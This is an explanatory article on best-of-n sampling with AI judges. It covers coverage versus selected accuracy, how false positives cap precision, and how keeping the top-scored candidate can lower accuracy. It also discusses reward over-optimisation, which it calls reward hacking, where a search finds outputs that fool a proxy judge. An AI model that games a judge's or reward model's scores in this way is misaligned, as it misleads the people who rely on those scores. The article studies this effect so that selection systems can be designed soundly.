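# Selecting among many AI-generated solutions with an AI judge, and where it breaks down

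## How generating many answers and keeping one works

Best-of-n selection is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model attempts the same problem n times, a second system scores the attempts, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The attempts differ because a language model picks each piece of its text partly at random, so the same prompt leads to different lines of reasoning and often to different answers. The model that writes the attempts is the generator, each attempt is a candidate, and whatever scores or accepts the candidates is the judge (many papers use the word "verifier"). The method assumes that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. This is often true, but judges make mistakes, and the value of extra attempts depends heavily on which mistakes the judge makes.

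### One problem, eight candidates

A shop raises the price of an £80 coat by 25% and later cuts the new price by 25%. What does the coat cost now? The price rises to £100 and then falls to £75, but it is easy to assume the changes cancel out and answer £80. Suppose a generator produces eight candidate solutions to this problem and a judge scores each from 0 to 1.

| Candidate | Final answer | Correct? | Judge's score |
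|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £80 | no | 0.62 |
| 2 | £75 | yes | 0.91 |
| 3 | £80 | no | 0.35 |
| 4 | £60 | no | 0.10 |
| 5 | £75 | yes | 0.78 |
| 6 | £80 | no | 0.55 |
| 7 | £75 | yes | 0.40 |
| 8 | £80 | no | 0.30 |

Candidate 2 has the top score, so the system returns £75 and the user never sees the other seven.

The simplest alternative is a majority vote, which uses no judge and keeps the most common final answer. Here four of the eight candidates end in £80 and three in £75, so the vote returns the wrong price. Voting fails whenever one wrong answer is more common than the correct one. It is also hard to apply to a proof or a long program, because no two candidates are likely to match.

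Some judges accept or reject candidates without scoring them. Suppose this one accepts every candidate it rates at 0.5 or more, which lets through candidates 1, 2, 5 and 6. Its true positive rate, the share of correct candidates it accepts, is two out of three, or 67%. Its false positive rate, the share of wrong candidates it accepts, is two out of five, or 40%. The system still has to pick one of the four accepted candidates. If it picks at random, it returns the right price half the time.

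### Two factors: a correct candidate exists, and the judge selects it

To measure how reliable the procedure is, suppose we run it on 100 problems like the coat problem, with eight candidates for each. At least one candidate is correct on 90 of the problems, and the judge gives its highest score to a correct candidate on 72. Coverage, the probability that at least one of n candidates is correct, is therefore 90%. Papers also call this pass@n, or pass@8 in this case. Selected accuracy, the probability that the candidate we keep is correct, is 72%.

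Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the probability of success as the probability that a correct candidate exists times the probability that the judge selects it, given that it exists. In the example, the second factor is 72 out of 90, or 0.80, and 0.90 × 0.80 gives the 72% success rate. Separating the factors is useful because they are improved in different ways. More attempts or a more varied set of generators can raise the first. A better judge raises the second but doesn't help with the ten problems on which every candidate is wrong.

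Oracle selection means selection by a judge that never errs. Its selected accuracy equals coverage, 90% here, and researchers use it to measure how much accuracy a real judge loses. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, pooled the attempts of all the systems on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark on which AI agents carry out tasks on the command line. They found that oracle selection would solve 98.9% of the tasks. Users can't get that score because an oracle needs the answer key.

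If each attempt at a problem is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^n. In the coat example, if p is three in eight, eight attempts give coverage of about 98%. The formula holds for one problem at a time, and it is a mistake to apply it to an average success rate over many problems. Iyengar gives an example from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solves the average problem there on 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would bring coverage to 96%. The model's measured success rates on the individual problems give only 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems and extra attempts at those add little coverage.

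### What can serve as a judge

A reward model is a model trained to give each candidate a numerical score. A reasoning judge is a language model that writes out an analysis before its score or verdict. In *JURIST*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoning judge to choose between computer programs. It reads two candidates at a time, reasons about them and votes for one, and after several rounds the candidate with the most votes wins. On a set of 131 recent programming problems, picking at random among a strong generator's candidates gave 76.0% selected accuracy, the judge gave 84.7%, and oracle selection would have given 87.0%.

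Tests are another kind of judge. Software runs a candidate program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones. A formal proof checker, such as Lean, does something similar for mathematics. It checks every step of a proof written in a formal language and accepts or rejects the proof as a whole. *VERITAS* (2026), a system for finding formal proofs, starts with plain best-of-n selection, using such a checker as the judge. Selection with a proof checker is about as close to oracle selection as a real judge comes, but only for problems that someone has translated correctly into the formal language.

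### The 2021 experiment on school maths

In 2020, Nichols and colleagues generated several outputs and ranked them for collaborative storytelling, using human preferences as the training signal. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) is the reference point for mathematics. It introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve, each taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-3 models were bad at these problems because one early mistake was enough to ruin the rest of a solution, and the models had no way to go back and correct it.

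The researchers first trained a generator on the problems for two passes through the data. They then had it write 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. Finally, they trained a separate model, the judge, to predict those labels. For each new problem, the generator wrote 100 candidates and the system returned the one the judge rated most likely to be correct.

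The team deliberately stopped training the generator early. Longer training kept improving its single best answer, but sharply reduced the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts, because the model became overconfident and its attempts covered fewer possible solutions. A generator that is better at one attempt can therefore be worse for best-of-n. The training labels also marked solutions as correct when they reached the right number through bad reasoning, so the judge learned in part from false positives.

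The gain was still large. A 6-billion-parameter generator with a judge of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that this gain was roughly equal to that from a thirtyfold increase in model size. In its summary of the work, OpenAI reported that its system scored 55% on a test from the dataset, while a small sample of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. The judge didn't help when there were few training problems, probably because it memorised the right answers before learning anything general about sound reasoning.

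Cobbe and colleagues also varied the sizes of the generator and the judge separately. A large generator with a small judge did much better than a small generator with a large judge. They took this as a hint that the judge often used fairly coarse cues to tell solutions apart rather than checking them thoroughly.

That reading fits their other finding, that accuracy with the 6-billion-parameter models rose as the number of candidates per problem increased to 400, then started to fall. They attributed the fall to longer searches turning up wrong solutions that the judge rated highly. They partly remedied this by taking a vote among the few solutions the judge rated highest and returning the most common answer. Keeping three to five solutions for the vote worked best with 100 candidates, and keeping about 30 worked best with 3,200.

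### Where the procedure is in use now

The procedure has spread well beyond school arithmetic, which is no longer a challenge for the best models. Its most visible use is in coding agents, which edit and run software for a user. OpenAI gave its agent Codex a best-of-n option in June 2025 and left users to choose among the results, according to the announcement quoted in the forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*. Cursor's October 2025 code editor release, *New Coding Model and Agent Interface*, let users run up to eight agents in parallel on one prompt, each in its own copy of the code.

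That December, Cursor added a judge, which picks a winner once all the agents have finished and explains the choice in a comment. According to a Cursor employee, the judge analyses the logic of each solution and explores the surrounding code to confirm that the solution is right, and it does not specifically optimise for style, size or cost. Cursor's April 2026 version has a command that runs one task on several models at once. Another agent only comments on the results, and the user picks one or asks for several to be merged.

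Mathematical proof search uses the procedure on a far larger scale. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that NVIDIA entered in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Three versions of one model wrote 384 candidate proofs per problem in the first round. Two of the versions then gave each proof 16 independent judgments, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 rated it complete and correct. If no proof passed, the generators revised the most promising ones using the judges' criticisms, for up to eight rounds. At the end, each finalist received 48 more scores, and the proof with the best average went to the official graders.

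NVIDIA's system goes beyond best-of-n because it revises candidates over several rounds, though it still selects which ones to keep at every stage. It follows the design of *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), whose search started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 written analyses of each proof. NVIDIA's system scored 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal threshold, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two.

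In the third use, which users don't see, developers let a judge filter the training data for their next model. In *Marathoner* (2026), a large model attempted 53,000 computer tasks in each of three software environments for agents, and only the runs that passed every test were used to train a much smaller model. That left between 13,000 and 14,200 runs per environment, about a quarter. Where no test exists, developers can use a model's preferences instead. In the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), developers sampled several responses to each user request, had a judge rank them by comparing pairs, and fine-tuned on the ranked data. They report gains in clarity and consistency of style, qualities that have no answer key.

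### Selecting outputs and training on the judge's scores

In best-of-n, the judge's scores determine which candidate to return, and the generator doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, developers use the scores to adjust the generator's parameters after each batch of attempts, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The same judge can be used for both. Kwok and colleagues used their judge's scores to pick among finished attempts at coding tasks. In separate experiments, they used the scores as the training reward, which made learning about 1.8 times as sample-efficient on a robotics benchmark and 1.1 times on MATH.

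Filtering training data lies between the two, since the judge only chooses among finished candidates, but a model then learns to imitate the chosen ones. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for agents that act in the physical world, describes a pipeline that uses both filtering and reinforcement learning. The developers first trained a model by reinforcement learning and had it write four candidate lines of reasoning per question. They kept the candidates whose final answer passed the same check that had supplied the reward, and trained a fresh copy of the model on them. They then put that copy through a second round of reinforcement learning.

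The difference between selecting and training matters most when the judge is wrong. With selection, a bad candidate that fools the judge does harm only if the generator happens to produce it among its n attempts. Training rewards the generator for every such candidate, so it learns to produce more of them.

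## Judges that accept or reject, and the ceiling on extra attempts

### Coverage grows fast on one problem and slowly over many

On a single problem, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds rises quickly with more attempts. If each attempt succeeds half the time, all ten of ten attempts fail only about one time in a thousand. Across a set of problems, the share solved grows much more slowly, because the generator solves the easy ones in the first few attempts and later gains must come from the hard ones.

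In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, grows with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of the competitive programming problems in CodeContests with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. On MATH, the even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57%. For most models and benchmarks, coverage c after n attempts roughly followed a power law, −log(c) ≈ a × n^(−b), where a and b are positive constants that vary by case. Once coverage is high, each doubling of n therefore shrinks the share of unsolved problems by about the same proportion. The fit was poor in some cases, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs.

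The power law is surprising because the chance of failing any one problem should shrink exponentially with more attempts, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) plotted each problem separately in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and found that exponential decline. The average falls more slowly because the problems vary in difficulty. If the solve rates in a benchmark are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average share of problems still unsolved after n attempts is 1/(n + 1). That leaves 9% after ten attempts and 1% after 100, and most of those problems have solve rates close to zero. More generally, the average share unsolved follows a power law with exponent b if the density of problems at solve rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) when p is small. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions. When b is smaller, more problems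 are nearly impossible and the share solved grows more slowly.

This is why the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH falls so far short of what its average solve rate suggests. Adding a second generator helps less than one might hope because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found that the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems have a correlation of 0.80. Mixing the two models added 1.6 percentage points of coverage, compared with the roughly 5 points expected if they failed independently.

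### A measured gap between coverage and selected accuracy

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, Brown and colleagues raised coverage from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000. They tried choosing answers by majority vote, by the highest reward model score, and by a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. In Iyengar's analysis of the same samples, majority-vote accuracy stays near 43% while coverage reaches 98%.

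A correct answer that turns up in one attempt out of a hundred adds to coverage, but the vote misses it because it never becomes the most common answer. The reward model could in principle have found it. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct final answers from the easier GSM8K benchmark and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them, so a good judge had something to detect.

These models are from 2024, and better judges have since closed much of the gap on some tasks. The reasoning judge that Qin and colleagues trained came within about two points of oracle selection on recent programming problems. The remaining gap depends on the judge's two error rates and on how hard the problems are, and this relationship is exact for a judge that accepts or rejects.

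### The success formula

Iyengar derives selected accuracy for a system that generates n candidates, has the judge accept or reject each one, and returns one of the accepted candidates at random. If the judge accepts none, the system returns nothing, and this counts as a failure. For a single problem and a single generator, the formula needs three probabilities:

- p is the probability that a candidate is correct.
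- τ (the Greek letter tau) is the true positive rate, the probability that the judge accepts a correct candidate.
- f is the false positive rate, the probability that the judge accepts a wrong candidate.

A candidate is correct and accepted with probability a = τp. It is wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). So the judge accepts a candidate with probability s = a + f(1 − p).

The judge rejects all n candidates with probability (1 − s)^n, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. An accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s. Multiplying these gives selected accuracy:

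S_n = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

The number of accepted candidates doesn't affect the probability that one chosen at random from them is correct. Iyengar proves this by putting the candidates in random order and taking the first one the judge accepts, which is equivalent to choosing at random among all the accepted ones. That first accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s, however many rejections came before it.

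The formula therefore also covers a system that generates one candidate at a time and stops at the first acceptance. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this takes 1/s attempts on average. Once the judge has accepted a candidate, further attempts can't raise the probability of success. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, early stopping matched the success rate of a fixed number of attempts and used 5–25% less of the budget.

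As n grows, the second factor approaches 1 and selected accuracy approaches a/s, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. This limit is the precision ceiling. More attempts make the judge more likely to accept something, but they don't make an accepted candidate more likely to be correct. Under this rule, S_n never falls as n rises, whereas it can fall when the system keeps the top-scored candidate.

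### Hard problems suffer most from false positives

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct candidates (τ = 0.9) and only 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05). On a problem where one attempt in ten is correct, a = 0.09 and s = 0.09 + 0.045 = 0.135, so the ceiling is 0.09/0.135, or 67%. With ten candidates, selected accuracy is 51% and coverage is 65%. The table compares this problem with an easier and a harder one.

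| Solve rate p | Precision ceiling | Selected accuracy, 10 candidates | Coverage, 10 candidates | Selected accuracy, 100 candidates | Coverage, 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 95% | 99.9% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 51% | 65% | 67% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 7% | 10% | 15% | 63% |

The judge is equally accurate in all three rows, but on the hardest problem there are 99 wrong candidates for every correct one. It accepts 5% of the wrong ones, or about five, along with at best the one correct candidate. A positive result from a good medical test is unreliable for the same reason when the disease is rare.

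On the problem with p = 0.01, false positives lower the ceiling much more than false negatives do. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise the ceiling from 15% to 48%, while accepting every correct candidate would raise it only to 17%. When the judge rejects a correct candidate, it mostly means more attempts are needed, because the generator can produce another. When the judge accepts some wrong answers, extra attempts produce more wrong answers that pass.

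With few attempts, the true positive rate matters more. For a single candidate the formula reduces to S_1 = τp, so the judge cannot raise the success rate and lowers it whenever it rejects a correct solution. Iyengar shows this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, using a language model that rates how likely each patch is to be right. With one attempt per bug, rejecting every patch rated below 0.5 cut the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%. Iyengar's proposed method for choosing thresholds used no judge for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

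The judge's false positive rate also limits how many attempts are worth making. If the judge accepts at least 5% of wrong candidates on every problem, a bound in Iyengar's paper implies that selected accuracy is within one percentage point of its ceiling by 100 attempts, however hard the problems are. Coverage can keep rising for thousands more attempts with little benefit to the user. A very low false positive rate hardly matters when there are few attempts. Over ten attempts, a judge that accepts one wrong candidate in a thousand lowers selected accuracy by at most one percentage point, compared with a judge that has the same true positive rate and no false positives.

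*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) examines how to divide a fixed budget of attempts among many problems. It finds that giving the hardest problems the most attempts works well only when the model already solves most of the set. Attempt k + 1 at a problem with a known solve rate p adds p(1 − p)^k to expected coverage. This is highest at p = 1/(k + 1), so an eleventh attempt adds the most on a problem that the model solves one time in eleven and almost nothing on one it solves one time in ten thousand. On hard sets, the best published rule that favours hard problems captured at most 13% of the gain available from an ideal division.

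Bae did better by using a related model's past results to guess which problems were solvable. With an accurate judge, this raised the share of the hardest set that was solved from 14% to 27%. The advantage remained when the judge wrongly rejected 20% of correct answers, but it almost disappeared when the judge accepted 5% of wrong ones. One would expect this asymmetry from the formula, since 5% is large compared with the solve rates in a hard set.

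The ceiling limits weak generators just as it limits hard problems. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) compared models on two sets of short programming problems. It used the benchmarks' original tests as the judge and much larger test suites to measure true correctness. For several weak models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so no number of attempts judged by those tests would let these models catch up.

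### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

So far a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer. That is often unrealistic in software, where a program with a hidden bug may do more harm than no program at all. Stroebl and colleagues therefore scored a correct answer as +1, no answer as 0, and a wrong answer as a loss of between 0 and 8. They generated 200 programs for each problem in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. They then put the programs in 1,000 random orders and, for each order, simulated stopping at the first program to pass the tests.

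With a loss of 4, the best maximum number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown (two Llama 3.1 models and two Code Llama models), even if computation is free. With a high enough loss, the best number was zero.

The best number of attempts is small but above zero, for reasons that aren't obvious. If a problem's solve rate were known in advance, every attempt would offer the same odds, and the system should either keep trying until the judge accepts something or never start. Accepting an answer has positive expected value only if its probability of being correct exceeds c/(1 + c), where c is the loss from a wrong answer divided by the gain from a correct one. With c = 4, that threshold is 80%, well above the 67% ceiling in the example with p = 0.1.

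In practice the system doesn't know how hard the problem is, and every rejection is evidence that it is hard. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model in which problems are either easy or hard. They set its values from measurements of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In their data 58% of problems are easy, with a solve rate of 87%, and 42% are hard, with a solve rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. Updating the odds after each rejection gives these figures:

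| Attempt, after the judge has rejected all earlier ones | Probability that the problem is hard | Judge accepts a correct program | Judge accepts a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |

By the third attempt, an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts. If it does four times as much harm, the system should stop after one, and if it does ten times as much, the system should make no attempts at all.

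The numbers are specific to this setting. HumanEval's original tests are limited, and a stricter judge would raise the best number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues also found that, with more attempts, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply for some models, such as Llama 3.1 70B, and only gradually for the Code Llama and Command families. They couldn't explain the difference, and they didn't measure how much harm a wrong answer does in any real deployment. The reasoning still applies to other tasks whenever the judge accepts some wrong answers, problems differ in difficulty, and a wrong answer is worse than none.

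### Answers accepted late are more often wrong

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in mathematics. They had the model Qwen3-8B write up to eight solutions per problem. The judge was a program that compared each final answer with a reference answer. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get at least one accepted and one rejected solution. Three mathematicians with PhDs then checked 100 accepted solutions from each group, without knowing which group a solution came from.

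The mathematicians rejected 28% of the solutions the judge had accepted for problems that needed two attempts, 35% for three to four attempts, and 49% for five to eight. Most of the rejected solutions had the right final answer, since the judge had already matched it to the reference. A typical false positive was a lucky guess, with reasoning that didn't support the answer. Someone who needs only the final answer would count fewer errors. The mathematicians' stricter standard is the relevant one for proofs and for training data meant to teach a model to reason.

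Two language models checked larger samples, and their rejection rates also rose from the first group to the last but were much lower than the mathematicians'. One model rejected 12% of solutions in the first group and 24% in the last, and the other rejected 7% and 13%. If the mathematicians were right, both models missed more than half of the false positives.

Rao and colleagues explain the trend with a simplified version of the reasoning above. Suppose the judge accepts every correct solution and 5% of wrong ones, and that it accepts one solution out of N. The simplest estimate of the acceptance rate s is then 1/N, which determines both the estimated solve rate and the probability that the accepted solution is wrong. That probability is about 5% for N = 2, 16% for N = 4 and 37% for N = 8. At N = 20 the acceptance rate equals the false positive rate, so the estimated solve rate is zero and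 the probability of error is 100%. This is too confident, because one accepted solution in N attempts is weak evidence about the true solve rate. The risk of error still rises with N if the calculation allows for this uncertainty by initially assuming that all solve rates are equally likely.

For a given problem, the eighth candidate is as good on average as the first, but the problems still unsolved by then tend to be harder. The number of attempts before the first acceptance is therefore a warning sign that requires no extra computation, and a system could use it to pass late answers to a stricter judge or a person.

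The effect also matters when developers use accepted solutions as training data. In one experiment by Rao and colleagues, sampling 16 solutions per problem instead of two gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about three times as many training examples, but its average score on five mathematics benchmarks was lower (20.7 versus 21.7). They attribute the lower score to lucky guesses among the examples that turn up only after many attempts. The difference is small, and harder examples may also be more difficult to learn from for other reasons.

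### What the formula assumes

The success formula is exact if, within each problem, the candidates are independent and p, τ and f stay the same across attempts. If these values differ between problems, one applies the formula to each problem and averages the results.

Averaging the judge's error rates across problems before calculating the ceiling can give a badly wrong answer. In the earlier example with p = 0.01 and a 5% false positive rate, the ceiling is 15% on every problem if the errors are spread evenly. If the judge instead makes no false positives on 95% of the problems and accepts every wrong candidate on the remaining 5%, its average false positive rate is still 5%, but the average ceiling is 95%, though it would take hundreds of attempts to get close. This could happen if most wrong candidates for a problem share one mistake, like the £80 answers in the coat example, and the judge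 either recognises that mistake or doesn't.

Real judges can be closer to the second case than the first. When Iyengar ran the public tests for CodeContests on 80,403 programs, the false positive rate was zero for most problems and high for a few. With rates this uneven, the accuracy of the selected programs keeps rising over many more attempts than a single average rate would suggest. On SWE-bench Verified, the language-model judge was more lenient on easy bugs, and using separate error rates for each bug reduced the error in predicted success from 5.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

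The rates also depend on both the judge and the generator. Test suites, for example, accept a larger share of the wrong programs that stronger generators write, so a developer who switches to a new model has to measure f again. Judging the same candidate repeatedly doesn't solve the problem of wrong verdicts either if the judge tends to repeat its mistakes.

Independence between candidates is harder to guarantee. It fails if a system shows the generator its earlier attempts, or if all the candidates follow one plan. Ten solutions built on the same wrong plan all fail, so coverage is closer to that of one attempt than of ten. Iyengar warns that duplicate or near-duplicate candidates may bias the formula's predictions, especially when n is large.

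Iyengar used 32 samples per problem to predict the accuracy of the selected solutions for up to 8,192, and compared the formula with a power law fitted to the same samples. With a simulated judge, the formula was off by 1.9 points on average and the power law by 7.6, but that judge was designed to satisfy the formula's assumptions. With the real CodeContests tests, the formula was off by 2.1 points and the power law by 2.8, averaged over predictions made from between 8 and 64 samples per problem. The power law was slightly more accurate at predicting coverage, which involves no judge and so has no ceiling.

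## Keeping the top-scored answer, and why more attempts can hurt

### Why the top score is usually too high

Extra attempts can lower selected accuracy when a system keeps the candidate with the highest score, but they can't when it picks at random among accepted candidates. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions. The bidder with the highest estimate of an item's worth wins, but that estimate is usually too high, so the winner overpays.

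A judge's score likewise combines the candidate's true quality with some error. If 100 candidates were equally good, the winner would simply be the one the judge overestimated most. When candidates differ in quality, a top score reflects both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for a simple case, in which quality and error are independent and normally distributed. If the errors average zero, then a candidate with score s has

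expected quality = m + (s − m) × V_q / (V_q + V_e)

where m is the average quality, V_q is the variance of quality and V_e is the variance of the judge's errors. If the two variances are equal, half of a candidate's lead over the average is error. With 100 candidates and both standard deviations equal to 1, the top score is about 3.5 above average, but the candidate's true quality is only about 1.8 above. A perfect judge would find a candidate 2.5 above.

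This is disappointing, but the winner's true quality still rises, reaching about 2.3 with 1,000 candidates. For it to fall, the judge's errors have to be worse among the candidates it scores highest. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. It may keep favouring length in answers so long that the extra text no longer helps, and a search through many candidates will find such answers. When the judge's score keeps rising with more selection but true quality stalls or falls, this is called over-optimisation, or in many papers, reward hacking.

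### The 2022 experiment with a model in place of people

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy drop beyond 400 candidates. Measuring such a drop precisely would have taken a very large number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and defined its scores as true quality. They used it to label which response scored higher in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. For each prompt, they used a proxy to choose one of n responses and scored that choice with the gold model.

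To measure how much selection changes the output, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let P(y) be the probability that the system returns response y after selection, and Q(y) the probability that the generator writes y in a single attempt. The KL divergence is the average of log(P(y)/Q(y)) over the responses the system returns, and it is zero if selection changes nothing. For best-of-n, the researchers used

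KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. This gives 5.9 for 1,000 attempts and 10.0 for 60,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, later proved that the expression is an upper bound and not the exact value. If a generator always wrote the same response, for example, the true divergence would be zero for every n.

The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, it followed the curve

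R = d(α − βd)

where R is the gain over a single attempt. The constant α describes the initial gain and β how quickly further selection erodes it. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 attempts, and it correctly predicted a later run with up to 60,000.

The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, losing the whole gain takes far more attempts than reaching the peak. If quality peaked at 100 attempts, the gain would return to zero at about five million.

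Larger proxies produced larger gains and lost them more slowly. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter generator with one of 6 billion parameters raised the starting quality and reduced the benefit of selection, but quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The safe amount of selection in this experiment therefore depended mainly on the judge.

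The gold model stands in for human raters, and Gao and colleagues warn that results from this set-up might not carry over to human judgements. Reward models tend to resemble one another, so the proxies may have agreed with the gold model more than they would have with people. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what human raters choose and what they want.

The models were small by current standards, but researchers still use the design. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They propose a scaling law based on information theory for the case where the proxy's accuracy depends on how much preference data it was trained on. The law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

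### The best correct score against the best wrong score

Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the rise and fall. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) explain when to expect this pattern on problems whose answers are either right or wrong. The system returns a correct answer exactly when the highest-scoring correct candidate outscores every wrong one. With few candidates, the result depends mostly on which group scores higher on average, but with many, it depends on which group produces more extremely high scores, that is, on the upper tails of the two score distributions.

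A second attempt raises selected accuracy if a randomly chosen correct candidate outscores a randomly chosen wrong one more than half the time. The upper tails determine what happens in the long run. This gives four patterns:

| A correct candidate usually outscores a wrong one | Group with the stronger upper tail | Selected accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| yes | correct | rises towards 100% |
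| no | correct | falls at first, then rises towards 100% |
| yes | wrong | rises at first, then falls towards 0% |
| no | wrong | falls towards 0% |

If both groups have normally distributed scores, how accuracy changes with more attempts depends on the mean and standard deviation of the correct candidates' scores (μc and σc) and of the wrong candidates' scores (μw and σw). Accuracy rises and then falls when μc > μw and σw > σc, meaning that correct candidates score higher on average but the scores of wrong ones are more spread out. If the spreads are equal, then with enough attempts the top-scored candidate will almost always come from the group with the higher mean.

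Suppose that half of all candidates are correct. Correct candidates' scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong candidates' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. The probability that a candidate is correct peaks at 69%, at a score of 1.8. It falls to 37% at a score of 4 and 12% at 5, because wrong candidates' scores are more spread out and so make up most of the scores that high. With more attempts, the top score is more likely to fall in this range.

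Yano and colleagues also estimate when the wrong candidates catch up. The best of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). Setting this equal for the two groups gives the crossover

n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) )

n* is very sensitive to the spread of the judge's scores for wrong answers, σw. With a gap of 1 between the means and σc = 1, n* is about 259 if σw = 1.3 but about 7 if σw = 1.5.

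The crossover is a rough scale and not the best number of attempts. It ignores the share of candidates that are correct, and the approximation behind it is poor when n is small. Here is the selected accuracy for the same two cases, calculated without the approximation and with half of the candidates correct:

| Attempts | σw = 1.3 (n* ≈ 259) | σw = 1.5 (n* ≈ 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% |
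| 5 | 69% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 61% |
| 100 | 68% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 21% |

Accuracy peaks at about 15 attempts in the first case, far below n*, and at five in the second. Yano and colleagues report that n* was closer to the best n in their simulations. With σw = 1.5, accuracy is lower with 100 attempts than with one, even though the 100 almost certainly include a correct candidate.

Keeping the top-scored answer avoids the precision ceiling that limits accept-or-reject judging, and in the two favourable patterns accuracy approaches 100%, but slowly. With normally distributed scores, the error rate shrinks roughly as a power of n, rather than exponentially as it does with oracle selection.

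Halder and Pehlevan (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* by studying a simplified problem, based on linear regression, that they can solve mathematically. When the judge's standard for a good answer differs from the true one, the best number of attempts can be finite. Selection helps if higher scores go with smaller errors in the answer. Strong selection can make the result worse if answers with larger errors also tend to have scores further from the average, in either direction. That condition resembles wrong answers having more widely spread scores than right ones. A test on GSM8K, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the generator and Mistral-7B-Instruct as the judge, matched the predictions qualitatively.

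### How often real reward models meet the condition

Yano and colleagues tested their account on the samples that Brown and colleagues had collected for *Large Language Monkeys*. These cover 2,878 problem-generator pairs, with 10,000 responses for each pair. Yano's team scored the responses with six reward models and simulated best-of-n by drawing n responses and repeating the draw 1,000 times.

Correct answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases, and wrong answers had the larger variance in about 80%. Both were true in 71% of cases, where accuracy should rise and then fall as the number of attempts grows. By the same test, accuracy should rise steadily in about 18% of cases, fall steadily in about 10%, and fall before recovering in the remaining 1%.

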